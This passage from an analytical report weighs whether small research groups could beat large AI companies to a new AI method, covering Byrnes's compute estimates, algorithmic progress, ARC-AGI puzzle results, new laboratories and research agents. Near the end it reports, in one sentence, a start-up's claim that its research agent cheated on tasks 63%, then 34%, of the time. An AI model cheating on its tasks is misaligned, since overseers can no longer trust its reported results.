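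No LLM is known to have built such a company. But the comparison with Google looks doubtful now that Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research. LLMs have also produced new mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Byrnes defended his view in July 2026 in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. "RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets a reward when they work. AI companies use it heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes agrees that it matters a great deal in practice but thinks it adds little compared with imitation. In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from practically zero to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning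 then raises it to 90%. Imitation therefore doubles the chance 322 times, and reinforcement learning doubles it about 10 times.

Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning let models solve problems that the original models never solved, however often they tried. *ProRL is a pretty hard counter*, a post on LessWrong, treats their work as strong evidence that such training adds new abilities. Byrnes replied that small improvements can look like new abilities. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 36% of them. The second model may have learned no new kind of reasoning. That is a good reply, but anyone who needs the problem solved will care more about the higher success rate than about whether the reasoning is new.

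He was similarly unimpressed by the mathematical results he had looked at, because mathematicians could quickly understand them using concepts they already had. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and within days went beyond centuries of human ideas about the games. He still thinks LLMs can't figure things out over long periods as humans can, "not now and not ever". But he admits he finds it hard to turn this limit into predictions about what future LLMs will fail to do, so for now his claim is hard to test against new results.

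### Training on one gaming processor

Byrnes's figure of one gaming processor comes mostly from his view of how much calculation the brain does. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that GPT-4 took, or about 2 × 10²² operations. He thinks researchers would in practice use at least ten of Nvidia's data-centre chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten would finish the training in about 23 days. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $11,000.

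A small start-up could afford the computing even if his estimate is several times too low. One commenter on his essay estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times his figure, and that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025. That would buy only one full training run, though, and the search for the method might take thousands of failed experiments. The commenter thought cheap computing alone justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

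The June 2026 essay puts the requirement much higher, at a thousand or more times what the best gaming processor could provide. Existing programs that learn from few examples usually do more calculation for each one. EfficientZero V2, for instance, beats the human average across a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It does this by building a model of each game, using it to plan, and repeatedly reusing past experience. Learning language, physics and how people behave would presumably take far more calculation.

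Byrnes replied that his argument did not rely mainly on people needing few examples to learn. He added that people born blind, or deaf and blind, grow up about as intelligent as anyone else, even though they never receive most of the usual sensory data.

A start-up could raise the $3 million needed to buy a thousand gaming processors at $3,000 each, but few could raise the $3 billion needed for a million. The evidence doesn't show which number is closer to what a new AI method would need, because no one has a working system to measure.

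### How much work would remain

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to look useless for a long time, because LLMs will already do better at anything it can do. It would have to reach human understanding without copying human text, and he thinks whatever got it that far would take it further with little extra work. He expects that further step to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on LLMs, allows millions of person-years for the same step.

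Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thinks the first version would be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. In that case, it would work on a huge computer cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. He also estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled human level to far beyond the best human. If he is right, the owners of the largest data centres would get the new method working first, even if they had not invented it.

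Another commenter suggested that the brain's method might combine about twenty innovations. Evolution proceeds by small improvements, so each innovation should have been useful without the later ones, and researchers might find them slowly, one at a time. Byrnes answered that an AI with only some of them couldn't do anything that LLMs couldn't already do, so it would start to look impressive only when nearly finished. He asked what could hold it back after that, even with hundreds of person-years of experiments.

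LLMs seem to have needed a long series of small improvements, which suggests that a small group may not be enough to develop a new AI method. In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his essay calling this account of LLMs somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he wrote, it is because LLMs rely on data and compute in a way that a brain-like AI would not.

The note cites his *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), which draws heavily on work at MIT. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that better methods made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the team's small-scale experiments, the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and the team estimated that others in the literature added less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of at least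 220 unexplained. According to the team's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gain came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger, mainly the transformer. A company can therefore seem to keep inventing better methods when it is mostly running an old one on bigger computers.

Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and a correction to how companies balanced parameters and data, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to perhaps tenfold. He checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving could break down like this:

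| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software better suited to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| **All together** | **600** |

These are guesses, and he says he has no experience of training LLMs. A commenter on an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that reinforcement learning should count too, because it lets a small model match a larger one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes such training and estimates that the compute needed to match an existing ability level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Some of that drop may come from followers learning from the leaders' output rather than from new ideas.

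The MIT result has mixed implications for small groups. If few improvements matter, a large staff is less of an advantage. But an improvement that helps only in huge training runs will look useless on a small group's computers, and the group may abandon it.

Byrnes's own estimate of 30 person-years of work doesn't always favour a small group. Ten people would need three years. If they published a promising early result and a company put 300 people on it, the company could in theory finish in about five weeks. To finish first, the ten would need to keep the method secret, have their result ignored, or be nearly done when they published. Cheap training removes the companies' advantage in money, but their researchers could still have the idea first.

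### Small groups and the ARC puzzles

Small groups can compete publicly with the companies on the ARC-AGI puzzles. François Chollet introduced them in 2019, while he worked at Google, to test whether an AI can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, followed in 2025.

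That year the start-up Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network loosely inspired by the brain. It has only 27 million parameters and solved 40.3% of the original puzzles, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, then made a simpler and smaller version, the Tiny Recursive Model. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that it has 7 million parameters, less than 0.01% as many as most LLMs, and solved 45% of the original puzzles and 8% of the harder ones. The contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists *Less is More* as the first-prize paper.

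The model works by revising a draft:

1. It starts with the puzzle, a first answer and a set of numbers that serves as a scratchpad.
2. A network of just two layers updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle and the current answer.
3. The same network uses the scratchpad to revise the answer.
4. The model repeats the process up to 16 times.

Training took four Nvidia data-centre chips two to three days, which would cost roughly $400 to $600 at $2 an hour per chip. The result is a clear success for one researcher with a cheap idea, though she had the backing of a large company, as Bednorz and Müller did. Her model did better than several well-known LLMs, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it never led the field, because xAI's Grok 4 had scored about 67% and 16% on the two sets three months earlier.

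It also can't hold a conversation or write a program, and it needs more training before it can attempt a new set of puzzles. Nobody has shown that the method leads to general intelligence. The results also give little support to imitating the brain. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses traced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's success mostly to its repeated passes, not to its brain-inspired structure. Researchers are still exploring the approach, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites about a dozen variations.

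Other small groups scored higher by building on the companies' models. In December 2025 Poetiq, a start-up with six staff, reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with a system that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly criticise and improve its answers. In February 2026 Johan Land reached 72.9% with a system that was based mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and combined several methods for solving each puzzle.

| Small-group system | Cost | Score | Company models |
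|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, October 2025 | Roughly $400 to $600 to train | 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 | Grok 4 was already ahead on both |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | About $31 a puzzle | 54% on ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro matched it within weeks for about $16 a puzzle |
| Johan Land, February 2026 | About $39 a puzzle | 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% the same month for about $14 a puzzle |

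Land's result was about 19 percentage points above the best score for GPT-5.2 alone, and a run of 120 puzzles would have cost less than $5,000. One person can evidently get a lot more out of a model than its makers did. But he needed a model that took a large company to train, and his lead lasted only weeks. He also didn't show that his system would help with anything besides puzzles.

Small teams did better for a while on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses video games without instructions. In a 2025 preview contest, a team from Tufa Labs, a small research company, won with 12.6%, using a simple network that learned as it played. When ARC Prize released the full test in March 2026, the best company model scored only 0.5%. The games and scoring had changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard version of the test. Even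 if the small team had found a better way to learn, the companies passed its score within about a year.

### New laboratories with new methods

Several well-known researchers have left large companies to look for alternatives to LLMs, or at least for what LLMs lack. Most of their labs have few staff, but some have a lot of money.

| Laboratory | Led by | Money raised | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
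| Keen Technologies, 2022 | John Carmack, a video-game programmer | $20 million in 2022 | AI that learns continually from experience |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI | $3 billion by 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Ndea, 2025 | François Chollet and Mike Knoop | Not disclosed | AI that writes a small program to explain each new problem |
| AMI Labs, 2025 | Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | About $1 billion in 2026 | AI that learns to predict how the physical world behaves |
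| Ineffable Intelligence, 2025 | David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo | About $1 billion in 2026 | Reinforcement learning without human examples |

Silver's approach is probably closest to what Byrnes has in mind, since both take AlphaZero as a model. None of the five has yet shown a general system that rivals the leading LLMs.

Whether the billion-dollar laboratories count as small depends on what they are compared with. A billion dollars is about 0.14% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, but 40 times the budget that Goertzel wanted for a toddler-level AI. At $2 an hour, it would pay for 500 million chip-hours, enough to repeat the final training of DeepSeek's V3 about 180 times. The laboratories have far more money than they need if Byrnes is right about gaming processors, but may have too little to catch the companies if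 he is wrong.

These start-ups can choose their own direction. Safe Superintelligence began with a promise to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. But investors who put in a billion dollars expect it back eventually, and a rich start-up can still end up working on whatever pleases its investors. Keen fits this report's definition of a small group best. A breakthrough at one of the others would be better evidence for giving good researchers money and freedom than for limiting their funding.

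It is also hard to treat the laboratories as outsiders, because the companies trained some of the founders who now hope to replace the companies' method. Silver developed his methods at DeepMind, and Sutskever helped to build AlexNet at a university before working at Google and OpenAI.

### What research agents change

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could let a few people do the work of many. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Also in September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported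 that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

In an independent check described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, but they suggest that agents are better at running experiments than at interpreting them.

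Small groups can already use agents for narrow improvements. In March 2026 Karpathy left one running for about two days to speed up the training of nanochat. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, cutting the training time by about 11%. The start-up Weco AI claims more. *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), from the newsletter The Innermost Loop, reports Weco's claim that one of its agents spent eight days rewriting a research agent, and that the result beat two years of tuning by hand. It also reports that cheating by the research agent fell from 63% to 34%. Nobody independent seems to have checked these claims, and an agent that still cheats a third of the time needs close supervision.

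Agents could help a small group and still leave it further behind a large company. Suppose an agent does a researcher's day of work for $100. A group of ten people spending $5 million a year on agents could buy the equivalent of 200 more researchers, while a company with 5,000 researchers spending $5 billion a year could buy the equivalent of 200,000 more.

| | Small group | Company | Company's advantage |
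|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 10 researchers | 5,000 researchers | 500 times |
| With agents | 210 | 205,000 | 976 times |

The group now has 21 times as much labour, but its share of the total has roughly halved. The smaller share lowers its chances of being first to an idea the companies are also pursuing. The extra labour matters much more if the companies are ignoring the idea, because work that would have taken the ten people 20 years would now take about one.

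This assumes that labour is the main limit. Agents also need computers for their experiments, and if an improvement shows up only in huge training runs, extra labour won't replace the hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that this pattern could support arguments for or against a runaway in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. The companies can also run their own agents on the best models before anyone else gets them.

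Byrnes doubts that LLM agents will discover the new method by themselves. He says LLMs do best where people have already supplied the concepts and a computer can check the answers. An agent could therefore help a small group test its idea quickly, but it might be least useful for coming up with the idea.
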